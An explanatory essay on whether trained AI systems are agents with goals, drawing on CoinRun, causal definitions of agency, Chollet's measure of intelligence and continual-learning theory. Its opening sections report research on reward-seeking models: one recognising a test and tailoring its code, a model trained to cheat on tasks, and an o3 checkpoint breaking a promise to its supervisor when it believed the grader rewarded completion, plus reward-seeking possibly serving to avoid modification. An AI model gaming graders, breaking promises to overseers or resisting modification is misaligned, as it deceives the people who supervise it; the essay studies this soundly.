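In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported a well-known example of a system that learned the wrong goal. The system played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system was rewarded for collecting it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as having learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the system could run past it to the end of the level.

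"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so more training on those levels could not have separated them. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the system keeps its skill in new situations but uses it to pursue a goal that nobody intended. Armstrong's rough test for having a goal gives a sensible result here, since the system reliably reaches the end of the level and that is therefore its goal, if it has one.

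Treating the trained system as the agent doesn't affect the weak form of the thesis, because the system is still a capable agent with a goal. But researchers then can't determine that goal from the training objective. They have to test the system in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior.

That is easy with a coin and much harder with a language model that knows it might be in a test. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is to get high scores will act alike as long as the grader rewards helping users. The researchers can distinguish them by changing only what the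 model believes the grader rewards and watching what it does.

The researchers couldn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models treat such statements with suspicion. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the setup as a test and wrote its code the way the users supposedly preferred. The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as established fact. The claims were about harmless points of programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.

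A single false belief proved hard to interpret. If a model learns that graders like comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be chasing a score, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In preliminary experiments, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted them. So the researchers made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. In one copy the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D, such as the users, prefers the alternative. In the other copy the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the feature appears:

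gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

R is the share of outputs with the feature. If comprehensions appear in 80 percent of the first copy's programs and 30 percent of the second's, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the experiments, reports that the training used about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference and roughly 20 million tokens of text for each copy.

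To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap shifted much less in a second cheating model, built on Kimi K2.5, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

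The main experiment used checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that targeted capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between the other authorities stayed nearly flat, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

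A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, broke its promise 87 percent of the time. The copy with the opposite beliefs broke it 9 percent of the time. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. Believing that the grader favoured completion therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and by nearly 70 late in it.

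The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87 percent doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9 percent is more remarkable, because it shows how much of the model's honesty depended on what it thought would score well. The researchers also suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general. The models were unfinished, and the results hold only for the kinds of coding task tested.

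Still, the late o3 checkpoint responded to new beliefs about reward, somewhat as a planner responds to a new objective. These results are hard to fit with the view that a system trained by reinforcement learning only repeats what earned reward before, though that view described CoinRun well. The definition doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, so the experiment doesn't identify the model's final goal.

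The phrase "the goal it was trained on" also becomes unclear. In CoinRun, the system departed from the training objective, since it passed up coins that would have earned reward. A reward-seeker pursues the score more closely than its developers would like and departs from what they meant the score to represent. It resembles AIXI, which seeks reward whatever a teacher attaches it to. A competent reward-seeker would even be fairly flexible at runtime. If it learned that the grader now rewarded B, it would pursue B as well as its skills allowed, while its final goal stayed the same.

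### How training makes a trait more common

Evolutionary biology offers a way to think about why a model should acquire goals that nobody rewarded directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait through natural selection, also describes reinforcement learning on a language model's answers. In its simplest form, which assumes that answers pass on their traits unchanged, the equation is

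Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the share of answers that have it. The weight w measures how strongly training favours an answer, and w̄ is its average. The trait spreads if it tends to occur in the answers that training favours.

Suppose a model thinks about how the grader will check its work in 20 percent of its answers. Those answers pass 75 percent of the time, and the others pass 50 percent of the time. If each round of training favours answers in proportion to their pass rates, the average pass rate is 0.55 and the covariance between thinking about the grader and passing is 0.04, so the share of answers that think about the grader rises by 0.04/0.55, or about 7 points, to 27 percent. After ten such rounds it is above 93 percent, even though nobody decided to reward thinking about the grader. Real training is less tidy, because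 a change to the parameters affects all of a model's answers at once. But Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely followed what happened in models they trained with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question.

The trait can spread without causing the success. If the answers that pass also happen to be rude, rudeness will spread too, which is why the paper uses the term "hitchhiking."

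Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a similar purpose. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers could directly counter the pressure behind a bad trait. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

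Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking may start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. For example, if 1,000 rounds of training are spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind is reinforced in about 10 rounds, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000.

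This makes the obvious remedy for goal misgeneralisation less reassuring. Developers could fix CoinRun by placing the coin in different parts of the level, so that running to the right would no longer earn the reward. The same variety would not correct a policy of doing whatever the grader rewards, because that policy finds the coin wherever it is. Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that a broader range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking. If the toy model is right, broader training makes a system more capable and more flexible at runtime, but also makes one particular final goal more likely. That tendency of current training methods would not count against the claim that equally capable systems with other goals could exist.

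### Calling the product a policy

So far the trained system has counted as an agent without much argument. Reinforcement learning researchers use the word for whatever their methods produce, and did so long before anyone trained large neural networks this way. They adopted it as a convention, not because they had found that such systems plan or want things. Some alignment researchers therefore advise calling the product a policy until there is evidence that it is more than that. They argue that calling it an agent from the start is like a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". If a policy turns out to work by planning towards a goal that it represents internally, "agent" is a fair description, but researchers have to establish this for the particular policy.

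The advice has drawbacks, because the standard vocabulary is hard to avoid and "policy" is also ambiguous. AlphaZero's developers use the word for the part of the network that suggests moves, but the whole program, including search, is also a policy in the sense of a rule from positions to moves. A policy in the second sense is only a function. The parameters of a chess network on a disk don't pursue anything until a machine runs them repeatedly and carries out the moves. So for the first answer to work, "the trained system" has to mean the parameters together with whatever runs them, supplies their inputs and acts on their outputs.

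It is fairly safe to say that for nearly any goal there is a policy that scores well on it, since a table of good responses would be enough. The orthogonality thesis needs more than that. It needs a system that has the goal and uses its intelligence to reach it. A high score alone can't establish this. In CoinRun, running to the right scored perfectly on the training levels even though the system wasn't pursuing the coin.

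The experiments on o3 come closer to showing agency, because when researchers changed what the model believed would earn reward, its actions changed accordingly. This is close to a causal definition of agency, under which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. But the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further. If the agent is strictly the trained system, with its parameters fixed when training stopped, the copy that broke its promise and the copy that kept it were two different agents. Describing them as one model that adapted to new beliefs requires accepting that an agent can remain the same agent through at least some training.

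## The agent as the system plus its learning process

If the two copies of o3 were one agent with two sets of beliefs, that agent has to include the further training that gave it those beliefs, as the learner does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also offers a formal reason to treat the learner as the agent. It defines an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had had different effects. By this definition, the process that trains a policy usually counts as an agent, and the finished policy usually doesn't.

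The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though its size suits the pipe as well as the firm's price suits its market, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

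### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

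pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it goes left, the chance is 0.30, so it should go right.

Suppose experimenters move the cheese so that q = 0.1. The mouse now has a 70 percent chance of finding the cheese if it goes left and a 30 percent chance if it goes right. A mouse that learns of the change before it settles on a policy will go left. A mouse that has already settled on going right, and doesn't know about the change, will still go right. Kenton and colleagues call the first kind of change a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. With a real mouse, experimenters could run many rounds and let the mouse learn from earlier ones. Moving the cheese in every round would be a pre-policy intervention, because the mouse has time to adjust. Moving it in a single round, after the mouse's habits have settled, would be a post-policy one. Only pre-policy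 interventions can show whether something is an agent.

The experimenters don't need to know in advance that the mouse is making a decision or that it wants cheese. They can start with three variables: the direction the mouse takes, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. They then change the rule behind one variable at a time and see whether the other rules change. The mouse's policy changes in response to p and q, but p and q don't change in response to anything, so the direction is the only candidate for a decision.

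Two more experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the experimenters set q to 0.5, the mouse has an even chance of cheese wherever it ends up, and it stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is. Its position therefore mattered only as a way of getting cheese. If they set p to 0.5 instead, the mouse has an even chance of ending up on either side whatever it does, and it stops adjusting to where the cheese is. It was therefore responding to the cheese because its choice could make a difference. The procedure labels the direction as the decision and the cheese as the goal. The cheese counts as the goal partly because nothing in the model comes after it. If the model also included the mouse's weight, the cheese might turn out to be a means as well.

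Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. The most demanding one is that every agent responds optimally to every change. Real mice don't respond optimally, and neither do most networks partway through training, so an actual experiment would give less clear results.

### Thermostats and trained policies

An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

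They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The policy is generally not an agent, because it does not change when the effects of its actions change. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

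In CoinRun, if the developers had scattered the coins before training, the learning process would have produced a policy that looks for coins. So by this test, the learning process has the goal of getting coins, although the trained system just runs to the right.

Including the learning process can also reveal influence that an analysis of the deployed system alone would miss. Some content recommenders may nudge people towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. To prevent this, researchers proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. On a diagram of the deployed system, the recommender then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit the user model to past clicks, which depend on how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions.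 If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data, the user model and the policy would all change. The learner is therefore adapting to its influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

The words "in general" matter in the verdict on frozen policies. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because one can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed, but one can tell some trained systems too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) mentions several systems that take on new goals without further training if someone writes the goals in a formal language for describing sequences of events. A language model that reads that the heater now cools the room can also reverse its advice without any change to its parameters.

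In a related result summarised in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of the world. A trained system could therefore pass the test without help from its learning process if training gave it such a model and its inputs reveal what has changed. AlphaZero's chess network fails because its input has no way to represent that the aim is now to get a knight to a corner. The test is therefore hardest for narrow policies made of learned heuristics to pass, and easier for the broadly capable systems that the orthogonality thesis is mainly about.

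### Process and skill

Chollet (2019) makes a similar argument about intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He imagines an engineer who looks at one task from an IQ test, works out the solution and writes it as a program. The program solves the task, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone writes down a proof.

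Learning from data doesn't automatically make a program intelligent either. Chollet's example is a program that stores a good response for each situation in a video game and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data, it could play any game for which developers can generate unlimited examples. More examples would make it better at the game but no better at anything else. Developers can thus give a program skill through either data or built-in knowledge without making it intelligent.

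He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His formal framework separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates, which is a frozen version of what the system can do at a given task. For AlphaZero, the learning algorithm would be the intelligent system and the network it produces for Go would be a skill program.

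If Chollet is right that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skill, Bostrom's intelligence axis ranks learners. The trained AlphaZero chess player would have no place on it, however well it plays, because it has finished learning. This seems too strict. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency but agrees that the efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as useful for research and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one.

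*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a way to keep both ideas. It defines acquisition efficiency as

I = ΔC / W

where ΔC is the useful structure that a system gains during a period of learning and W is the physical work it dissipates in the process. If a system gains 1,000 bits of useful structure for 10 joules, its efficiency is 100 bits per joule. After deployment, it may learn nothing more, so ΔC and the efficiency are both zero. But it still has the 1,000 bits, and the paper counts that stock as the intelligence of the deployed system. This is closer to Bostrom's usage, because a system can be skilled at prediction and planning whether or not it is still learning.

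*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies a similar distinction to agency. It requires an agent to have a "policy generator", which works out courses of action from the agent's goals, observations, memory and abilities. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state, is not an agent under this definition because its policy is fixed. The generator can be a large pretrained model that plans as it runs, so a system whose parameters are fixed after training can still be an agent if it can produce new plans.

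### Designers and natural selection

If the agent includes whatever created the system, it is hard to say where the agent ends. The thermostat's designers would be part of the agent, and perhaps also the company that employed them and the customers whose complaints led to a new model. All of these would have led to a different thermostat if heaters worked differently.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends on which variables the model includes. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out the readings instead, it becomes the goal.

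*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to agency as a whole. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior choice of reference frame. When a person uses a stick, for example, the agent could reasonably include the stick or exclude it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The argument suggests that no experiment could settle whether the designers are part of the thermostat unless someone first decided where to draw the boundary.

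Natural selection is a harder case. If early humans had lived in an environment that rewarded other traits, selection would have produced different people. So humans together with the evolutionary process that shaped them pass the causal test, just as a policy together with its training does. Chollet notes that evolution, markets and science as an institution all fit common definitions of intelligence. He thinks people don't call them intelligent because they aren't human-like enough.

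However, each person also passes the test alone, since people change their behaviour when they learn that its consequences have changed. The two agents have different goals. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, while many people use contraception. Suppose people who wore hats began to have twice as many surviving children. Over many generations, selection would favour any heritable liking for hats, but a person who learned of the change might still not wear one.

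A learning process and its product can differ in the same way, as they did in CoinRun. Treating the learner as the agent then gives an awkward answer about final goals, because one could say that the CoinRun learner's final goal is to get coins even though the trained system that acts in the game runs to the right. If the trained system were powerful and had a harmful goal, the learning process's good objective would do little to make it safe.

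Parts with different goals sometimes make up a single agent. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses which action to take. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5 for one action and 3 for another. The actor takes the first action, and the actual reward is 2. Once the critic lowers its prediction for that action below 3, the actor switches to the other one. Neither part has reward as its goal, but the whole system moves towards reward. In the model of Kenton and colleagues, the system contains two agents if the actor and critic are represented separately, and a single reward-seeking agent if those details are left out.

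They didn't explain why the simpler description was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) does so by treating a group as one agent when its joint behaviour can be predicted successfully by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. On this approach, a learning process and its product would form one agent with the training objective as its goal only if that goal predicted what they did together. It does for the actor-critic system, but not for CoinRun once the coin has moved. Contraception suggests that it doesn't for natural selection and humans either.

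### A learner that accepts any objective

A general learning algorithm can have nearly any training objective. For any goal B, there is a learner whose objective is B. This seems to make the orthogonality thesis immediately true, much as a planner with a replaceable utility function did.

Before training, though, that learner can't do B. AlphaZero's untrained network suggests poor chess moves, so if the intelligence axis measures present skill, the learner starts at the bottom. The axis could instead measure what Chollet calls a system's potential at a task, which is the skill of the best program the system could generate after an ideal course of training. A learner can then have high potential at B before it has learned anything about B. But this measure assumes the ideal course of training is given, and finding one may be most of the work of becoming good at B.

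A learner's potential also varies with the objective. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem, so a learner that does well on some problems has to make assumptions that fail on others. Chollet cites a finding from psychology that people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point, although only the goal has changed. Practice might reduce the gap, but the example shows that a general learner can start with abilities that suit one goal much better than its opposite. This counts against the idea that one learner could serve every goal equally well, but it doesn't refute the thesis, which allows different learners for different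 goals.

It is also unclear whether a learner that accepts any objective has a goal of its own. Chollet assumes that his intelligent system tries to generate skilled programs and says he doesn't attempt to model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, likewise describes his definition as not depending on whether a system sets its own goals. In the basic version of his framework, the system returns to a blank state before each new task, but an agent that pursues a final goal would have to keep that goal while it learned other things.

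One reply is to count the objective as part of the learner. Two learners that run the same algorithm are then different agents if one trains on A and the other on B. The thesis becomes the claim that for nearly every goal there is a learner that has that objective and becomes highly competent at it. Algorithms like AlphaZero's are good evidence for this claim for games. The claim is no longer trivial, because there might be objectives that no feasible learner could master.

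### Learning that the system does for itself

Another reply is to include only the learning that the system itself carries out. A thermostat could run the heater for five minutes every morning, check whether the room got warmer, and reverse its rule if it didn't. It would then adapt to the altered heater without its designers' help, so it would pass the test on its own. AIXI and human beings also do their own learning. This reply excludes the designers of the ordinary thermostat from the agent, and it excludes natural selection, which acted on a person's ancestors.

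*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives some biological support for this limit. It extends Chollet's measure by dividing the competence a system gains by the data, energy, development and time it uses, then multiplying by how well the system keeps itself viable. A system that gains modest skill while maintaining and rebuilding its own organisation may count as more of an agent, in the biological sense, than a high-performing machine that others specified. Bostrom's account does not require an agent to maintain or rebuild itself, but the comparison still captures the difference between a learner and something that others have taught.

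Limiting the agent in this way has two drawbacks. The first is that we still have to decide what belongs to the system. AlphaZero improves by playing against itself, with no human choosing its moves, but engineers decide when to start, which game to play and when to stop. The network and the program that updates it run together during training, but afterwards someone can copy the network elsewhere and leave that program behind. One could reasonably say either that AlphaZero taught itself or that its developers trained it.

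The second problem is that the limit excludes most of the training that made the learner an attractive answer. Researchers gave the two copies of o3 their beliefs through further training, so if only a system's own learning counts, the copies are two agents again. Likewise, if developers retrain a system that was good at A for B, the systems before and after retraining are two agents. The limit therefore fits agents that keep learning as they act, but under it most of today's retrained models count as separate trained systems.

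### Judging a policy without its history

Another approach ignores the creation process and judges a system as it is now. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions for some goal, given those beliefs. The beliefs must change in accordance with Bayes' theorem as new inputs arrive, but they needn't be true, so a machine that didn't know about an altered heater could still be an agent with a false belief about heaters. This definition treats two identical machines alike, even if an engineer designed one and the other came together by accident. However, it requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, which would exclude most real systems.

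A more forgiving measure comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese, and as little else as possible, also gives an 80 percent chance of going towards it. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual moves is

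0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score 0.

This measure scores a frozen policy without reference to training, so the trained system can be goal-directed to some degree. MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the earlier test by Kenton and colleagues for depending on an arbitrary modelling choice. One can draw essentially the same causal model of the mouse with or without separate variables for the rules behind its behaviour, and the test finds an agent only when the model includes those variables.

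Unlike the causal test, the score covers only the situations in which someone observed the policy. On the training levels of CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same behaviour, so both goals would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence that a policy pursues it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to three, the score of an optimal policy for that target fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because many other policies would have done well too.

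Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese behaves like one that doesn't. Even when there is cheese, it may be unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any piece or just a full stomach. They conclude that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. They seem right about the choice of candidate goals, but some models still fit better than others. Once the coin has moved, "run to the right" predicts the CoinRun policy better than "get the coin".

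Language models are harder to test in this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues its goal optimally and that researchers can observe everything relevant. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents, so the paper looks for representations of goals inside the model.

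The newest causal definition, from Jørgensen and colleagues, is close to the 2022 one. It requires an agent to respond rationally to some utility function in every context. Anything responds rationally to a utility function that is the same for every outcome, so they also require a non-trivial agent to have different policies in at least two contexts. A frozen policy is therefore a trivial agent at most. But a policy's inputs can include information about a change, and its response to that information is already part of the policy. Abel and colleagues observe that one can therefore call the same policy adaptive, because its actions vary with its inputs, or fixed, because it always gives the same action for the same input.

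## Whether a learner is only a larger policy

An algorithm's learning procedure usually stays the same while it learns. Someone who knows that procedure, its starting point and everything the learner has experienced can work out what the learner will do next. A learner is therefore also a history-based policy, a fixed rule that maps a system's history (everything it has done and observed so far) to an action. On this description, the trained system and the learner are both policies and differ only in what their inputs include, so the choice between them may seem to be only a matter of wording.

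A two-armed bandit shows how this works. The player faces two slot machines, left and right, and doesn't know how often each pays. Every pull pays 1 or 0. A simple learner keeps an estimate of each machine's payoff, starting at 0.5 for both. It pulls the machine with the higher estimate, or the left one if they are equal, and then moves that machine's estimate halfway towards the payoff it received. Its choices for the shortest histories are:

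| What has happened so far | Estimates (left, right) | Next pull |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.5 | Left |
| Left paid 1 | 0.75, 0.5 | Left |
| Left paid 0 | 0.25, 0.5 | Right |
| Left paid 1, left paid 1 | 0.875, 0.5 | Left |
| Left paid 1, left paid 0 | 0.375, 0.5 | Right |
| Left paid 0, right paid 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | Right |
| Left paid 0, right paid 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | Left |

The table stays fixed while the learner's estimates change. Its first and last columns alone, if extended to all histories, would completely describe the learner's behaviour. A table covering the first twenty pulls would need about a million rows, because each pull has two possible outcomes, whereas the learner has to remember only two numbers.

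The same construction works for a neural network. If engineers fix the initial parameters, the update procedure and its settings, then the data received so far determine the current parameters and therefore what the network does next. If the procedure uses random numbers, the table gives probabilities instead of single actions. Under this construction, a system that is good at A and poor at B until someone retrains it is one large policy. It does B badly in rows whose history contains little training on B and well in rows whose history contains a lot, and retraining does not change the table.

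### Searching among base behaviours

Abel, Precup and colleagues accept this description in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They define an agent as any function λ that takes a history and gives a probability for each action, and they write that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". This definition is their choice, since the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

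If every learner is a fixed function, it is unclear what it could mean for one to stop learning. Abel, Precup and colleagues answer by comparing the agent with a set of simpler agents, which they call a basis. A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis for each history, and the agent does whatever that member would do:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

Here σ(h) is the base agent that the rule picks after history h, and σ(h)(h) is what that base agent does after h. The basis *generates* an agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent in this way. For the bandit, a natural basis is "always left" and "always right". The learner in the table switches between them, so this basis generates it.

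An agent *sometimes reaches* a basis if there is some possible history after which it behaves like a single base agent forever. Otherwise it *never reaches* the basis. Suppose the right machine always pays and the left one never does. The learner pulls left once, gets nothing, and pulls right from then on, so it reaches "always right" after one pull. If both machines pay at random, a long enough run of losses will always send the learner to the other machine, so it never reaches the basis. Abel and colleagues call an agent that never reaches the basis a continual learning agent, relative to that basis and in that environment.

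Whether the bandit learner counts as still learning depends on the choice of basis. If the basis includes the learner's whole table, the learner matches a base agent from the start, so it counts as having stopped learning before its first pull.

The opposite trick can make a player that nobody would call a learner count as a continual learning agent. Imagine a player who always pulls left, on a machine that always pays. We can choose a basis of two odd players, one who pulls left on odd-numbered pulls and right on even-numbered ones, and one who does the reverse. The constant player matches the first on odd pulls and the second on even pulls, so relative to this basis it switches forever and meets the definition. The proof of the paper's first theorem generalises this by numbering the histories that can occur and building base agents that copy the given agent on every second history, or every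 third, and so on, and act differently on the rest. Every agent, in every environment, can therefore be seen as searching through infinitely many bases that don't contain it.

Abel and colleagues discuss the worry that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning must rest on some arbitrary reference object, but argue that engineers rarely have a free choice in practice. Someone who builds a neural network has already chosen a set of possible behaviours, one for each setting of its parameters, and a learning rule, such as gradient descent, that moves between them. Memory and computation limit both choices.

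This defence seems right for most engineering purposes. AlphaZero's chess network searched among the possible settings of its parameters for about nine hours and then stopped. But parameter settings needn't be the right basis for deciding what the agent in the orthogonality thesis is. A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, yet the model may still be switching between ways of handling a particular job months later, as its record of earlier work grows.

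*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) counts states instead of choosing base behaviours. In this account, an agent has converged when the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce its future behaviour can no longer fall. If only the right machine gives a reward, imitating the bandit learner from the beginning takes two states, one for the single pull on the left and one for all the later pulls on the right. After the first pull one state is enough, so the learner has converged. The answer still depends on the environment, and counting states is itself a choice of what to measure.

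Abel and colleagues later argued, based partly on the 2023 theorem, that agency depends on a frame of reference. They credit an early version of the idea to the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They also point out that when a learning algorithm uses a neural network to process what it observes, one can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which boundary one chooses.

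### A frozen network that learns from its context

Engineers now build systems for which the choice of basis matters in practice. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings. Each setting was a stream of related jobs, such as repairing one code library or correcting queries to one database. The model made 16 attempts at each new task, which the researchers scored before it could learn anything from that task. They then let it adapt in one or both of two ways. It could receive records of its earlier attempts in its context, the text it reads before acting, with its parameters frozen, or the researchers could update a small set of added parameters by reinforcement learning.

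The model succeeded in 28.8 percent of attempts without adaptation, 37.0 percent with changes to its parameters alone, 49.4 percent with the best method of changing only its context, and 51.6 percent with both. The gain from context varied widely between settings. Success rose from 15.6 to 53.2 percent on laboratory measurements in a simulated world, but only from 28.5 to 32.7 percent on the database, slightly less than reinforcement learning achieved there. With records in its context, the model spent fewer turns looking up things it had already found out. It also became more likely to submit a database query without trying it first.

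So a network with fixed parameters can improve more from experience than one whose parameters change. It is less clear whether such a network would pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test of agency, because a record of past successes could help a model just by giving it examples to copy, without making it responsive to the effects of its actions.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this possibility on six models, including Qwen3.5-9B. In one experiment, a model saw five earlier attempts at a programming problem, each scored by how many of the problem's tests it passed. The researchers kept the attempts the same but showed the model true scores, random scores, or inverted scores that made the worst attempt look best. In 213 of the 360 combinations of problem and model, seeing earlier attempts with true scores brought no improvement over starting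 fresh. In another 133 it did, but true scores worked no better than at least one kind of false score. The model improved and did better with true scores than with both kinds of false scores in only 14 combinations.

The scores did affect the models' answers. Kwon and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B was slightly more likely to reproduce an attempt it had seen if the attempt had a high score, and slightly less likely if it had a low one. But the largest effect of a score was about 14 percent as big as the effect of showing the attempt. Marking every attempt as a complete failure lowered the share of answers that repeated an earlier attempt only from 30.5 to about 27 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when the model had not seen the attempts.

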